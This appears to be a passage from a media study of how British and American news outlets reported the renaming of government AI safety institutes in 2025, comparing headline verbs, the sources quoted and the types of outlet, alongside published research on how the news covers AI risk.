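Seven headlines were stronger than their articles, four were weaker, and 15 gave much the same impression. All seven of the stronger headlines said that a government had got rid of "safety". They included all four American headlines that used a verb meaning "remove".

Most of these headlines are defensible. At least five of the seven put "safety" in quotation marks, so read literally they report only that the word was removed, which is true. Meyer's headline is harder to defend because it says Britain dropped its "AI safety focus", while his article says the institute still explores some security risks.

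Some of the classifications are close calls. The number of headlines stronger than their articles would be five if Meyer's article counted as a retreat and Jennings-Trace's headline as mainly about a pivot, and nine if Kowatek's and Jackson's articles counted as narrowing.

| Verb in headline | Retreat | Narrowing | Relabelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Renaming | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
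| Other | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 4 | 13 | 9 | 26 |

Articles with "drops" or "removes" in the headline divide between the three readings in almost the same way as those with "renames" or "becomes", so the verb is a poor guide to the article.

The country of publication is a much better guide to how a report described the change. Of the 17 British reports, 11 described it as a narrowing, four as a retreat and two as a new label. Of the nine American reports, seven described it as a new label, two as a narrowing and none as a retreat. The official texts probably explain most of this difference. The British government had named a subject the institute would not focus on, whereas Howard Lutnick had listed duties that reporters could match with the old ones.

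### Limits of the sample

The 26 reports are not a random sample. They include no opinion pieces and nothing from the Guardian, the BBC, the Financial Times, Bloomberg or Axios, whose stories many of the other outlets followed. The Independent and LBC ran the same Press Association report, which counts once.

The classification of the American articles is based mainly on their opening paragraphs. Sites change headlines after publication, and the headlines given for MeriTalk and UKTN come from the articles' web addresses, which may preserve an earlier version. Nobody has independently repeated the classification.

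### The people quoted

The British reports quoted a small group of people, most of them official.

| Voice | Reports, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Ministers or the technology department | 16 |
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | 8 |
| The institute (Ian Hogarth) | 6 |
| Civil society groups | 4 |
| JD Vance | 4 |
| University researchers | 0 |

The civil society figure counts two people, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact. Fortune called the Ada Lovelace Institute an independent research institute, so Birtwistle could go in a separate row for independent researchers, but the number of critics would stay the same. Reporters quoted Vance in as many articles as all the critics of the UK's AI Security Institute combined, although he had no role there.

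None of the 17 reports quoted anyone from the AI Now Institute, although the institute published a statement on the change. The American reports quoted an even narrower range of people, usually only Lutnick.

### The first twelve hours

The government's press release (DSIT, 2025) explains much of this pattern. It included quotations from Peter Kyle, Hogarth and Amodei, and a reporter on a deadline could build a complete story from them. Eleven of the 17 reports printed Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change", and twelve quoted or paraphrased the department's sentence about bias.

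The apparent embargo also made it harder to find people who could respond, because critics can't easily comment on a document they haven't seen and reporters may have promised not to show it to them. Meyer sent questions to the government and Hogarth, but the government hadn't answered when his article went up. He had added Birtwistle's emailed comments by 12:58 that afternoon, London time, nearly 13 hours after publication. The Press Association didn't quote Birtwistle or Dudfield until its second report.

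By then several sites had published without criticism, and most did not return to the story. Birtwistle and Dudfield were useful to reporters that morning because they had short statements ready and their organisations had been interested in the Paris summit earlier in the week. Their concerns about bias and transparency therefore became the main criticism of the renaming. An organisation that took two days to analyse the change had little chance of appearing in these reports.

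Copying spread some claims further than the evidence justified. TechCrunch's story reached Slashdot, and ronjor (2025), a forum moderator, posted it under the title *UK drops ‘safety’ from its AI body, now called AI Security Institute*. Kowatek's copy says that the words "safety", "harm", "existential" and "threat" did not appear in the government's January plan. Jennings-Trace repeated the claim for three of the four words, crediting TechCrunch. Jackson, writing about the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of the same month, said only that it scarcely mentioned safety.

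In the United States, too, Creative Collaboration was still describing the new centre on 4 June, a day after Lutnick's announcement, from a 29 May Axios story based on an early draft. It said the centre would keep much of the same function, with an added focus on international coordination. Lutnick's announcement had said the international work would include opposing foreign regulation.

Trade bodies and trade sites also carried the official text with little change. ADS, the British defence and aerospace association, published it as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a title that could suggest the institute was new. SecurityInformed (2025) still used the department's verb "recast" three days later.

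### General and specialist outlets

General outlets used the strongest verbs in their headlines. The Independent, Fortune and NBC News published four of the 26 reports, and all four headlines contain a removal verb. Six of the 12 headlines in technology publications also contain one. Among the seven headlines from outlets that cover government, regulation or telecoms policy, only MeriTalk's contains one. Neither of the two security publications used one.

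General readers had probably never heard of either institute, so a headline about a new name would have meant little to them, while everyone knows the word "safety". Readers of FedScoop or UKAuthority were more likely to know what the institute was. But five of the seven policy outlets covered the American change, so some of this difference may come from the country rather than the type of outlet.

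General outlets were also more likely to quote a critic. Two of their three British reports did, compared with two of the 14 in specialist publications. Several of the specialist publications did little more than rearrange the press release.

Specialists had the advantage of coming back to the subject. Raywood's first report for SC UK quoted only Hogarth and did not mention bias. In his follow-up, after speaking to security companies, he concluded that the change was "more than a new name".

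All four articles that described a retreat came from technology publications. Two of them, in Computing and The Stack, mixed news with jokes and opinion, which general news reports seldom do.

People who read news through aggregators may see only the headline and a few lines. Ground News' *The Wiretap* entry placed a newsletter headline, "Trump Says Goodbye To The AI Safety Institute", alongside a FedScoop headline that used the word "rebrands". The two could easily be read as describing different events. Improve the News' *UK* item had a neutral headline that used the word "becomes", followed by two opposed narratives, A and B.

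### Research on AI risk in the news

Researchers have studied much larger collections of articles about AI, though not about the renamings. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers collected the text of 31,252 articles and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the harms described, finding 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. GPT-4o then sorted the harms into seven categories of risk. On 300 harms that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 0.90 out of 1.

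British and American outlets paid similar attention to most risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 36.8% of British articles and 37.3% of American ones, and discrimination and toxic content appeared in 21.2% and 20.2%. The main difference was in malicious use (cyber-attacks, disinformation and manipulation), which appeared in 38.0% of British articles and 31.1% of American ones, the lowest share of any country.

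Before the renaming, British news had covered malicious use nearly twice as often as discrimination. The government kept working on malicious use and dropped discrimination, yet coverage on the day of the renaming was largely about bias. This doesn't necessarily mean that reporters had become more interested in discrimination, since a government saying it will not work on something is more newsworthy than a government continuing to worry about cyber-attacks.

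Allaham and colleagues compared American coverage by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, an independent website, for 69 outlets with 7,893 articles between them.

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

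Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but they meant something different by it. Their examples included chatbots that favoured the left and Google's Gemini showing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman arrested after a mistaken facial recognition match.

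Lutnick's complaint about censorship and NIST's request to reduce "ideological bias" belong to the first kind of story, and Birtwistle's objection to the second. The British department's phrase "bias or freedom of speech" covers both. Readers with different politics could therefore agree on whether an institute should deal with bias while having quite different work in mind.

Outlets also differed by political leaning in how they covered "safety". Right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. The researchers chose the examples that show these contrasts, and the right-leaning group is small, at roughly 460 articles, or 5.8% of the American articles.

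Evidence on political differences in British coverage of AI is mixed. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brennen, which found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. The government made a similar choice between these concerns in 2025. Allaham and colleagues also cite a later study by Roe and Perkins, which found no strong polarisation in headlines about ChatGPT and AI. The 17 British reports can't settle the question because the only national newspaper among them, The Independent, was running agency copy.

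Catastrophic risks seem to get less attention than social ones. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranked six types of risk by how often they appeared in 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks came first and existential risks fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. This may help explain why so few reporters asked what would happen to the British institute's work on loss of control. The study is not independent support, though, because it covers the same period as the researchers' other study and uses similar methods.

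Journalistic habit may also partly explain negative headlines about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two AI models state the moral of each story, and found that North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary. When they allowed for how negative each article was, the gap fell to 5.0 points.

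The researchers also estimated that North American articles on other subjects had a 40.8% chance of being negative, compared with 33.1% for articles on AI. A word such as "cuts" in an American headline may therefore reflect how newsrooms there write about most subjects. The study included no British outlets. In the sample of 26 headlines, removal verbs were about equally common in both countries, appearing in seven of 17 British headlines and four of nine American ones.

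The data in all three studies end in September or October 2024, months before either renaming. Opinio Juris discussed the changes in both countries in 2025, but its subject was policy, not the press. The counts here are only indicative because there is no published study of this coverage to check them against. A proper test would take every report of the two announcements from a news database, including paywalled ones, and have at least two people classify the headlines and the articles separately.
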